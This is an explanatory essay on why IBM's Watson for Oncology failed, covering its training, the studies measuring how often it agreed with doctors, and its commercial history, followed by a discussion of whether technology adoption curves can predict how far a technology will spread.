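MD Anderson wanted the Oncology Expert Advisor to read a patient's medical records and suggest treatments. The University of Texas System, which oversees the hospital, later reviewed how the hospital had paid for the project. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that the hospital had spent $62.1 million and skirted the university system's procurement rules. According to Forbes in February 2017, about $39 million went to IBM and about $21 million to the accounting firm PwC, mainly for a business plan. IBM's first contract was for $2.4 million, and MD Anderson extended it 12 times. The project also bypassed the hospital's normal IT approval process, according to an extract from the review in *MD Anderson IBM Watson*, a post on the software company Databahn's blog.

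The reviewers examined contracts and payments, and said they were giving no opinion on the science behind the system or how well it worked. The $62.1 million is therefore good evidence of poor management, but it doesn't show that the software gave bad advice.

Lynda Chin, who led the project and left before it collapsed, described its technical problems to the medical news site STAT for a 2017 investigation, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to handle the acronyms, shorthand and mistakes in medical records. A worse problem was that the hospital had too few patients for Watson to learn from. Chin had hoped to find groups of patients who responded similarly to a treatment, but she said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients was "not a very big number".

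Suppose a researcher sorts 10,000 patients by four disease stages, five tumour types, five treatment histories and two age groups. That makes 200 groups, with an average of 50 patients each. If doctors gave half of each group one drug and half another, the researcher would be comparing about 25 patients with 25, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in survival.

Chin's account of the records is plausible, although she had some reason to stress the technical obstacles because the review had criticised purchases made under her leadership. MD Anderson made the problem harder in 2016 by moving to a new records system that nobody had connected to the adviser.

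### What went into Watson for Oncology, and what came out

At least at first, Watson for Oncology avoided the problem of reading records by having people do it. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details, including tumour type and stage, test results, earlier treatments and organ function. The nurse then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The Hospitalist reported that the system analysed more than 100 patient attributes. At hospitals that had paid to connect their records, such as Manipal Hospitals in India, the button was in the record itself. IBM said the software could also extract information from written notes, though a clinician had to check it.

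Watson returned a list of treatments in three colours. Green meant "recommended", amber "for consideration" and red "not recommended". It also provided journal articles and figures such as survival rates for each treatment.

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering taught Watson which treatment to recommend for which kind of patient, although IBM's marketing suggested that it had worked out these recommendations from the medical literature. STAT's reporters watched a training session on bladder cancer in which three oncologists and five IBM engineers had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. There was little evidence for any of the options. The radiation oncologist called this "the hard part of this whole game", because Watson might recommend a treatment without a trial to support it.

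Many of Watson's training cases were invented. Memorial Sloan Kettering had started with the records of real patients in 2014, but IBM decided that made-up cases, designed to represent groups of the hospital's patients, would work better. The hospital defended the change by arguing that old records reflect old standards of care, which is reasonable, since a patient treated in 2010 could not have received a drug approved in 2015. But Watson learned only what one or two doctors for each cancer would prescribe from the invented cases, and nothing about which patients had lived longer. By July 2017 the number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer.

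The system searched the literature only after it had made a recommendation, to find articles that supported it. This probably explains a complaint from Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when it had, and the study Watson cited covered patients whose cancer had spread. Watson could not explain its choice. On *Jeopardy!*, by contrast, Watson had chosen its answers by scoring the evidence for each candidate.

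Watson's advice was slow to update. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at the hospital, recalled that one conference presentation changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, while Watson needed new literature and new cases before it could catch up. After nearly six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer.

### How often Watson agreed with doctors

Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, meaning how often a hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists who discuss difficult cases together, chose a treatment that Watson rated as acceptable. Researchers entered the details of past patients and usually counted a green or amber rating as agreement.

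The best-known study is *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), from Manipal's cancer centre in Bengaluru. Studies in South Korea and China can be compared more directly because they covered the same two cancers, stomach and bowel. For stomach cancer, the South Korean study was *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), which covered advanced cases, and the Chinese study was *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020). For bowel cancer, the South Korean study was *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), and the Chinese study was *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal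 Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020).

| Study | Cancer | Patients | Green or amber | Green only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Somashekhar and colleagues, first comparison | Breast | 638 | 73% | 46% |
| South Korea, Choi and colleagues | Stomach | 65 | 88% | 42% |
| China, Tian and colleagues | Stomach | 235 | 54% | 43% |
| South Korea, Kim and colleagues | Bowel | 69 | 87% | 46% |
| China, Mao and colleagues | Bowel | 175 | 67% | 44% |

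The Indian study's famous 93% agreement rate came from a second comparison. The tumour board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, but Watson gave its advice in 2016, when some treatments were newer. The researchers therefore sent the cases of disagreement back to the board, which reconsidered them without knowing what Watson had advised. They did not send back the cases in which the board and Watson had agreed. Coiera (2018), a health informatics researcher, points out in the critique *Journal Review* that the rate could then only stay the same or rise.

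The size of the change supports Coiera. In the first comparison, the board and Watson disagreed on about 172 of the 638 cases. When the board reconsidered those cases, its choice matched Watson's in about 127. If the board's views had shifted that much, they had probably shifted in some of the other 466 cases too, turning some agreements into disagreements. Coiera would rely only on the first comparison. The study also left out several rarer types of breast cancer because nobody had trained Watson on them.

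Other agreement rates varied widely. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports rates at the Indian hospital of 96.4% for lung cancer, 92.7% for rectal cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer, and about 80% across nine cancers in Thailand. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found that Watson agreed with the specialists at a Shanghai hospital on 91% of 250 bowel cancer cases. A hospital in Copenhagen found agreement of about 33% in an unpublished study and decided not to buy the system.

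*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies covering 2,463 patients in India, China and South Korea. Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' choices in 81.5% of cases when amber options counted as agreement, and in 52.7% when only green ones did. The 81.5% must include the Indian study's second comparison, because the pooled agreement for breast cancer could not be so high without it. Using the first comparison instead would lower the rate to about 74%.

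### Why the rates varied so much

Many disagreements arose because Watson lacked the treatment a patient had received. In the Chinese study of stomach cancer, 55 of the 107 patients whose treatment Watson did not endorse had received SOX, a drug combination that is standard in China but was missing from Watson. Accepting SOX as an alternative to a similar American combination would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%. In *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, a Chinese study of advanced lung cancer, Watson agreed with the doctors in 121 of 165 cases. Another 28 patients had received one of two drugs that China had approved and the United States had not. Zhou and colleagues cite a lung cancer study in which adding two Chinese treatments to Watson would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%.

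Prices mattered too. For one type of breast cancer, Watson recommended the drug trastuzumab, but many Chinese patients could not afford it and had chemotherapy first. In one South Korean hospital's study, national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Doctors also knew things about patients that Watson did not take into account. One patient with lung cancer had active tuberculosis, which could have spread rapidly under the standard treatment, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first.

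Agreement rates for the same cancer could therefore vary widely. For stomach cancer, they ranged from 12% in one Chinese study, cited by Mao and colleagues, to 88% in South Korea. Part of this spread is chance, since the 12% comes from only 42 patients. But the rates also depended in large part on how closely a hospital's habits, budget and drug supply resembled those of a rich cancer centre in New York. In Denmark, doctors objected that Watson relied too heavily on American studies.

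### What agreement can and cannot show

Suppose a tumour board picks the best treatment for 90 of 100 patients. System A agrees with the board on those 90 and picks the best treatment for the other ten. System B repeats the board's ten mistakes, makes ten more on patients the board got right, and agrees with the board on the remaining 80. Both systems have a concordance of 90%, but System A is right for all 100 patients and System B for only 80. Following System A would improve care, while following System B would make it worse.

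Measuring concordance can rule out some bad systems, and a high rate of agreement can be useful where nobody can convene a tumor board. But doctors who already have a good board gain only when the system disagrees with them and is right, and a concordance study does not measure who was right. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a Dutch plan for testing Watson, rejected simply counting agreement and proposed scoring each treatment option on a scale from −2 to +2.

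A study in Thailand came closer to testing whether Watson or the doctors were right. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, paired Watson's green options with what doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok had prescribed. The two treatments were identical in 166 of 313 pairs. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment came from Watson, a safeguard also used in the 1979 test of MYCIN.

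The panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 of the 313 pairs (24%) and the doctors' choice unacceptable in 47 (15%), including 28 pairs in which it rejected both. When both were acceptable but one was better, the panel preferred Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times. So Watson was somewhat worse than the doctors overall, but it might have caught some of their mistakes. The study favoured the doctors by defining "acceptable" as in line with their hospital's practice, and favoured Watson by leaving out cases in which its treatment was not available in Thailand. IBM staff co-wrote the paper, as did Edward Shortliffe, who had developed MYCIN.

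An even better test would compare doctors' decisions with and without the system. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists such a study for OncoDoc2, another program for breast cancer. Doctors' decisions matched its guideline-based advice 72.9% of the time without the program and 93.4% with it. This shows that the program changed decisions, but not that patients benefited.

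### Did patients do better?

No published study assigned some patients to care with Watson and others to care without it, and then compared their health. The two Chinese studies in the table instead compared the survival of patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice with that of patients whose treatment did not. In the stomach cancer study, patients whose treatment matched survived for 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. In the bowel cancer study, patients whose treatment did not match were about 2.8 times as likely to die at any given time.

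Watson did not influence the treatment behind these figures, because researchers entered the patients' details into it only after doctors had treated them. The patients whose treatment Watson rejected also differed from the others to begin with. In the stomach cancer study, 92% of them had stage III or IV disease, against 79% of the others. A large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for stage, but they could not adjust for everything. Mao and colleagues report that doctors departed from Watson's advice for reasons including other illnesses, patients' preferences and an inability to pay, any of which could also shorten a patient's life.

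The SOX patients are another reason to doubt that better drugs account for most of the 14-month gap. They made up about half of the stomach cancer patients whose treatment Watson did not endorse, yet Tian and colleagues describe SOX as similarly safe and effective.

IBM did not want a rigorous trial at that stage. Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was then its deputy health chief, argued that many medical practices had never been tested in one, and asked whether anyone had run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because people can see what happens to someone who jumps without a parachute, whereas oncologists often disagree about how to treat the same patient, especially after a first treatment has failed.

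### Two investigations and a sale

STAT's 2017 investigation found that IBM had sold Watson for Oncology to only a few dozen hospitals and had published no scientific paper on how it affected doctors or patients. Some customers did not know how it worked. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center called it "a worldwide consultation", although its advice came from a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. IBM replied that the system was in its infancy but improving quickly, and that hospitals could adapt it to local practice. The Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors who trained it made no apology for their influence, because they thought their experience was the next best thing to a trial.

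In July 2018 STAT published a second investigation, based on slides that Norden had presented inside IBM the previous summer. The AI Incident Database reproduces it as *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended a drug combination that included bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab's label warns of fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a system test and that no real patient had received the advice. The documents did not mention harm to any patient.

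The slides also criticised the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Norden knew such studies first-hand, having co-authored the Indian breast cancer study. He warned that a rigorous study would be "a very high-risk endeavor" now that the product was on sale. A doctor at the Jupiter hospital had told IBM that the hospital bought Watson partly for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

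IBM told STAT that it had released 11 updates in a year and added national guidelines. IBM also called the report "not an accurate or timely representation", according to Morris (2018) in Fortune. IBM was right that the slides were a year old, but its executives had spent that year praising the product in public. In the spring of 2018, one of them said that Watson had taken in data on all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's past patients and results.

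Watson for Oncology grew from more than 50 hospitals in 2017 to 230 a year later. A forecaster tracking that number would have seen real growth, but the count included hospitals like Jupiter that rarely got anything useful from the system.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Neither side disclosed the price, which Bloomberg put at more than $1 billion. Truven, one of the companies that went into the division, had alone cost IBM $2.6 billion, and its main attraction was data on 100 million patients. Francisco Partners took over databases, drug reference information and medical imaging software, which customers were still paying for, and renamed the business Merative. Watson for Oncology was not among the main products IBM listed in the sale.

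### Weighing the explanations

Messy records and poor management did the most damage at MD Anderson. Messy records explain less of Watson for Oncology's failure, because staff could type in the details. But hospitals had to find someone to enter the data, on top of paying between $200 and $1,000 per patient and sometimes consulting fees. A report by the financial firm Jefferies found that potential customers were backing away because of the consulting costs.

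IBM's marketing explains why Watson caused so much disappointment better than it explains why the product was weak. A sales representative claimed that Watson could identify new approaches to cancer care, and the head of one American hospital group believed that it held data on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer. If IBM had claimed less, it would probably have signed up fewer hospitals and attracted less criticism, but Watson's advice would have been the same.

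The lack of data on outcomes was a more fundamental problem. For *Jeopardy!*, Watson had learned from thousands of clues with known answers. Cancer care had no comparable list of the best treatment for each patient, because each patient receives one course of treatment and nobody can observe what another would have done. IBM therefore used the doctors' preferences as the answers. This meant Watson could at best match its trainers, and the hospitals most able to pay for it already had their own specialists.

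Those specialists had little use for it. At Jupiter, Watson recommended the chemotherapy that oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old man with lung cancer. They found the articles it supplied reassuring, but learned nothing new. Bumrungrad's staff could teach Watson the Japanese guidelines they followed for stomach cancer, but saw no point in getting them back as recommendations.

Demand was stronger where specialists were scarce. A hospital in Mongolia with no oncologists followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time, which is the best evidence that a copy of expert opinion can be worth having. But the figure comes from a manager at Bumrungrad, whose company owned most of the Mongolian hospital, and nobody published results for its patients. The generalists there were also the least able to notice a bad recommendation. S. P. Somashekhar, the surgeon who led the Indian study,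 described a less extreme need. His board had time to discuss only one case in six, and Watson could give an opinion on the rest in seconds. In a Chinese study of 30 patients, using Watson saved about eight minutes per case.

Watson for Oncology might have survived as a cheap second opinion for hospitals with few specialists if it had listed the drugs those hospitals could get and afford. That would have been a much smaller business than the $200 billion market IBM saw in health care.

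### What doctors use in 2025 and 2026

Doctors did adopt question answering in large numbers a few years later, in a different form. The best-known product in the United States is OpenEvidence, which uses language models. A doctor can ask whether a drug is safe for someone with poor kidney function and get a short answer citing journal articles. The company said in July 2025 that more than 40% of American doctors used it every day and that it handled 8.5 million consultations a month. For December 2025 it reported about 18 million, though the two counts may not cover quite the same users.

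The July figure of 8.5 million consultations a month is about 400,000 a day over 21 working days. The United States has roughly a million practising doctors, so 40% of them is also about 400,000. If both figures are right, daily users asked an average of about one question each a day, which is wide but not very deep use. The 8.5 million and the 40% both come from the company, which sells advertising, much of it to drug makers, and so profits from a large audience.

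An American Medical Association survey published in February 2025 found that 66% of doctors had used some form of AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. The figures include tools that write up visits or suggest billing codes, so they don't measure how many doctors were asking AI medical questions.

Researchers have also run controlled trials of the kind that Watson never had, though most used written cases. In a trial published in 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford gave 92 doctors cases that required decisions about how to manage a patient, and let half the doctors use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Those doctors scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and took about two minutes longer per case. In the group's earlier trial, which tested 50 doctors on diagnosis, those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored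 92%. It seems that many doctors did not know how to use the model well or did not trust it when its answers differed from theirs.

Doctors can also trust an AI adviser too much. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with the help of a language model. The researchers planted mistakes in the model's advice to half of the doctors, who scored about 14 points lower than the rest. Watson's Mongolian users faced the same danger, which applies to any adviser whose mistakes are hard to spot.

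OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan primary care company, ran the largest study in real clinics. Their software checked clinicians' notes as they typed and warned of possible mistakes, using green, yellow and red signals much like Watson's. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. At follow-up, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The study is still stronger evidence than any published for Watson for Oncology, because it compared care with and without the tool. However, OpenAI helped to run it. The models have also improved a great deal since all of these trials.

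The newer tools do an easier job than Watson did. A doctor who asks OpenEvidence about a drug interaction wants information and will decide on the treatment herself. Watson recommended treatments, which required detailed knowledge of the patient and a position on questions where specialists disagree. The newer tools also search current literature for each answer, which avoids much of the retraining that slowed Watson down, though they can still misreport an article.

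OpenEvidence is free to doctors, who can sign up on their own phones and stop using it at any time. Watson needed a contract, a fee for each patient and often a project to connect it to the hospital's records, so the people who decided to buy it were seldom the ones who used it. A hospital could buy Watson for publicity and leave it idle, but doctors have no reason to keep using a free tool that doesn't help them. Frequent use of OpenEvidence is therefore better evidence that doctors find it useful than Watson's list of hospitals was, though it isn't evidence that the answers are right. Hospitals have since begun to buy language models too. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for hospitals in January 2026 and named Memorial Sloan Kettering among the first to adopt it.

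## Can adoption curves predict how far a technology will spread?

Watson for Oncology's hospital count was just over 50 in 2017 and 230 a year later. Adding the same number of hospitals again would bring the total to about 410 the following year, while growing at the same rate would bring it to more than 1,000. Successful technologies usually follow an S-shaped adoption curve instead, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off at a ceiling. Most forecasts are about that ceiling, and early figures contain very little information about it.

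### Hybrid corn

The classic study of adoption curves, *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957), traces how hybrid seed spread among American farmers, who began planting it on a large scale in the 1930s. Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing unlike plants, and it yields about 15% to 20% more than the older varieties. Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state and in smaller districts within the states. This let him describe the spread in any area with three numbers: the date it began (the origin), its speed (the slope) and the level at which it stopped (the ceiling).

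In a later article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he explained all three mainly by profit. He dated the origin to the year hybrids reached 10% of an area's corn land, which was 1936 in parts of Iowa and after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to where they could sell the most. Good southern hybrids appeared only in the mid-1940s, so the South's later start was not simply due to farmers being slower to accept them.

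The slope depended on how much a farmer stood to gain. Because hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, they added more bushels where yields were already high, and farmers in Iowa switched fastest. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but they had levelled off at roughly 30% to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where the seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. Griliches expected a ceiling of 70% to 80% in the South. He warned that a ceiling is "not unique or constant", since better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it.

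The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross had studied the same seed before him. They interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities and reported in 1943 that all but two had adopted it by 1941. Farmers tended to hear about it first from salesmen, but their neighbours did more to persuade them. Everett Rogers reviewed this study and several hundred others in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He divided adopters by how early they adopted: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%).

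Rogers's percentages are shares of the people who eventually adopt a technology, and nobody knows in advance how many will. Business writers therefore can't be sure that a technology has reached the early majority, though they often announce it. Suppose 16% of offices use some product. If every office will eventually adopt it, the next buyer is the first of the early majority. If only 20% ever will, four-fifths of the eventual buyers have already bought it, and the next one belongs to the late majority.

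### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The curve that Griliches fitted is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀) · e^(−rt))

Here A(t) is adoption after t years, A₀ is adoption at the start, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. Adoption grows at the rate dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K). When adoption is far below the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1 and adoption grows by a nearly constant percentage each year. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop. With r equal to 1, adoption takes about four years to rise from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and with r equal to 0.5 it takes about eight.

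Frank Bass, a marketing professor, published a related model in 1969 to forecast first purchases of durable goods such as refrigerators and televisions:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number of people who have bought so far, and dN/dt is the number of new buyers per year. M is the number who will ever buy, so M − N is the number still to come. The first bracket is the chance, per year, that each remaining person buys. Part of that chance, p, does not depend on other buyers and covers, for example, people who buy because of an advertisement. The other part, qN/M, grows with the share who have already bought, so q measures how strongly buyers influence the rest.

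In the Bass model, a product with a million eventual buyers, p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 sells at launch at a rate of 0.03 × 1,000,000, or 30,000 a year. Once half have bought, the rate is (0.03 + 0.2) × 500,000, or 115,000 a year. When 900,000 have bought, each remaining person is more likely to buy than before, but only 100,000 remain, so sales fall to 39,000 a year. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve, with q as the growth rate and M as the ceiling.

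In both models adoption can only rise. This works for first purchases of refrigerators, but it makes the models a poor guide to products that people try and drop. A curve of this kind fitted to the number of expert systems in 1988 could not have predicted a decline, but by 1992 companies had abandoned about two-thirds of the systems that Gill traced.

### Two ceilings, one beginning

Suppose two technologies each start at 1% adoption with a growth rate of 0.5 a year, but one has a ceiling of 20% and the other 80%. The last column of the table shows a third technology, with a ceiling of 20% and a growth rate of 0.55 a year.

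| Year | Ceiling 20%, growth rate 0.5 | Ceiling 80%, growth rate 0.5 | Ceiling 20%, growth rate 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 17.7% | 52.2% | 18.6% |

After three years, adoption of the first two technologies differs by half a percentage point. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.2 points at that level, which is too large to distinguish them. After ten years, one has nearly three times as many users as the other.

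The third column shows a bigger problem for forecasters. It matches the 80% column to the first decimal place after two and three years, although its ceiling is 20%. Even perfect surveys in those two years would not help a forecaster who had to estimate both the growth rate and the ceiling from them, because a slightly higher growth rate offsets a much lower ceiling. The two can be separated only once growth starts to slow, which happens after about six years in the first column and nearly nine in the second. Until then, the forecaster is in effect assuming a ceiling, and the curve only fills in the years before adoption reaches it.

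Real data produce the same problem. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied Bass models whose ceiling is estimated from the data. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted by the last year in the data, so the fitted curve tended to show adoption as almost complete, whichever year the data ended. Using data on 12 innovations, they added later years one at a time. For each 10% rise in the observed number of adopters, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and the estimate of q fell by about 10%.

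They also ran simulations in which the artificial data followed the Bass model, so the errors could not come from choosing the wrong curve. In conditions typical of marketing studies, the fitted ceiling could still be 20% too low and q 30% too high. A 20% error would be a good result for most of the forecasts in this history, but it comes from series of the length that marketing researchers usually have. The error grows when the data are noisier, cover fewer years, or end while adoption is still far below its ceiling. A forecast made in a product's second or third year has all three problems.

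Griliches had an easier task because the process he studied was mostly complete. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Hybrid corn*, his curves accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the data. Such a close fit in hindsight shows that he had the right shape of curve, but not that anyone could have predicted the ceiling for western Kansas from the first few data points.

His explanation of the ceilings is more useful to forecasters than his curves, because it relied on facts people could have collected beforehand. Corn yields and farm sizes were on record before hybrids arrived, and a careful observer could have guessed that adoption in the dry western counties would stop well short of 100%. The equivalent question about expert systems in 1985 was how many companies had a task like Digital's order checking, where mistakes were expensive and the input was already in a computer. An exact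 count would have been hard, but even a rough one would have been a better guide to the ceiling than three years of sales figures.

### The curves nobody drew

Another problem with collections of adoption curves is that they mostly show technologies that succeeded. Electricity, refrigerators, televisions and mobile phones appear in them because statistical agencies counted their users for decades, and agencies do not keep counting something that hardly anyone uses. Rogers, in later editions of his book, described this as part of the field's "pro-innovation bias", in which researchers look back at innovations that spread, because those left something to study.

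Suppose 100 new products each reach 2% of households within five years, then ten pass 50% and the other 90 stall or disappear. A book of the ten successful curves would correctly show that every product in it rose steeply after reaching 2%. A reader with a new product at 2% might conclude that a steep rise comes next, when the chance is one in ten. To calculate that base rate, she would need to count the 90 products the book leaves out.

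The adoption curve of INTELLECT, a database interface, looked healthy in 1985, when its rate of installation had just doubled. A product that later dominated its market could have had the same early curve.

### Gartner's hype cycle

One popular curve, the Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, includes disappointment. The research firm Gartner has published it every year since 1995. Its vertical axis shows expectations, not users. In Gartner's account, a technology begins with an "innovation trigger", such as a breakthrough that attracts the press, climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" as trials fail, and then climbs a gentler slope to a plateau of productive use. Gartner says that the full cycle often takes three to five years and that some technologies never reach the plateau.

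Gartner's yearly charts allow a direct test of the hype cycle, since anyone can compare where Gartner placed a technology in one year with where it placed it in the next. The history of question answering can also be read as a hype cycle, with expert systems in the trough by 1990 and language models on the way up, but that is less direct evidence.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of charts, which covered more than 200 technologies. According to TechRecipe's summary of the article, only a few had moved along the curve roughly as predicted, including cloud computing, 3D printing, electronic ink and natural-language search. More than 50 had appeared in only one year. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", and suspected that people think otherwise because they remember the stories that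 fit.

A technology that disappears from the chart has not necessarily failed. Podcasts, for example, appeared only once. Other technologies skipped the early stages, such as smartphones, which the writer David Gerard notes appeared on the upward slope in 2006 without ever having been at the peak. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's databases for the pattern and found that the evidence did not match Gartner's reports well. They thought peaks and disappointments were still worth recording, but within other models of how technologies develop.

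The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence from excitement to despondency to wide use, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. The one-fifth estimate is higher than Mullany's "a few out of 200", probably in part because Mullany looked for technologies that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved predictably. On either count, a technology's arrival in the trough is no reason to expect a recovery.

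Natural-language search did recover, which counts in Gartner's favour on question answering. But the charts cover more than 200 technologies, so a few would follow almost any path by chance.

### Forty years of electric motors

Even a correct forecast of a technology's adoption can mislead us about its effects. The standard example is the electric motor in American factories, which the economic historian Paul David used in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s. The table shows the share of factories' mechanical power that came from electric motors. The figures are from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and, for the last two dates, from David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

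| Year | Electric share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

A forecaster in 1904 could have drawn a logistic curve through the figures for 1899 and 1904. If the forecaster had assumed a ceiling of 100%, the curve would have given 62% for 1919 and 90% for 1929, which is too high but fairly close. A curve through the same two points with a ceiling of 30% would have given 28% and 30%.

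For most of this period the motors had little visible effect on productivity. David and Wright report that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

The reason is the way factories distributed power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical 1880s factory, in which a single steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts.

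At first, owners just replaced the steam engine with a motor. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Later, factories put machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. The next step, unit drive, gave every machine its own motor. Factories then no longer needed the shafts or the heavy walls and ceilings that held them up, so companies could build single-storey plants and arrange machines in the order materials moved through them. They could also change one department without stopping the others. Most of the gain came from this new layout, which a count of motors would not have measured.

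David's main explanation for the delay is that few owners would tear down a working factory to get the full benefit of electric motors. Electricity was also expensive until regional power companies cut their prices after about 1914. Motors were not the only cause of the productivity growth of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, which gave companies a strong reason to save labour. Once Britain started electrifying its factories, it did so faster than the United States, and it had largely caught up by the late 1930s. Yet its manufacturing productivity growth rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937.

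David's comparison held up fairly well, since American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s. But he and Wright were cautious about it. They thought it reasonable to infer that the late 1980s had been too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to follow or that computers would spread the way motors had. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, doubted that there was much delay to explain. He compared how much steam, electricity and information technology had contributed to growth, and found that information technology's contribution was already relatively large before 1995.

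David called the common mistake "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of middle age. Enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but the obstacles just ahead poorly. When the obstacles appear, other people decide that the technology was a delusion, which may also be wrong.

### The productivity J-curve

A useful technology can look harmful while a company reorganises around it. Suppose an insurer has 100 workers who each handle 10 claims a day, and it takes ten of them off claims for a year to redesign the work around new software. The company now handles 900 claims a day with the same payroll. Its measured productivity falls from 10 claims per worker to 9 because the redesign isn't counted as output. The next year all 100 workers handle claims again, at 12 a day each. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because the measure leaves out the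 cost of the redesign.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that whole economies go through this dip and rise when they adopt a technology with many uses. They estimated the unrecorded investment that accompanied research, software and computer hardware in the United States. Including it puts the level of productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. These gaps built up over decades, and between the two dates the correction adds only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. For AI, they found a small but growing effect in 2018, well before ChatGPT.

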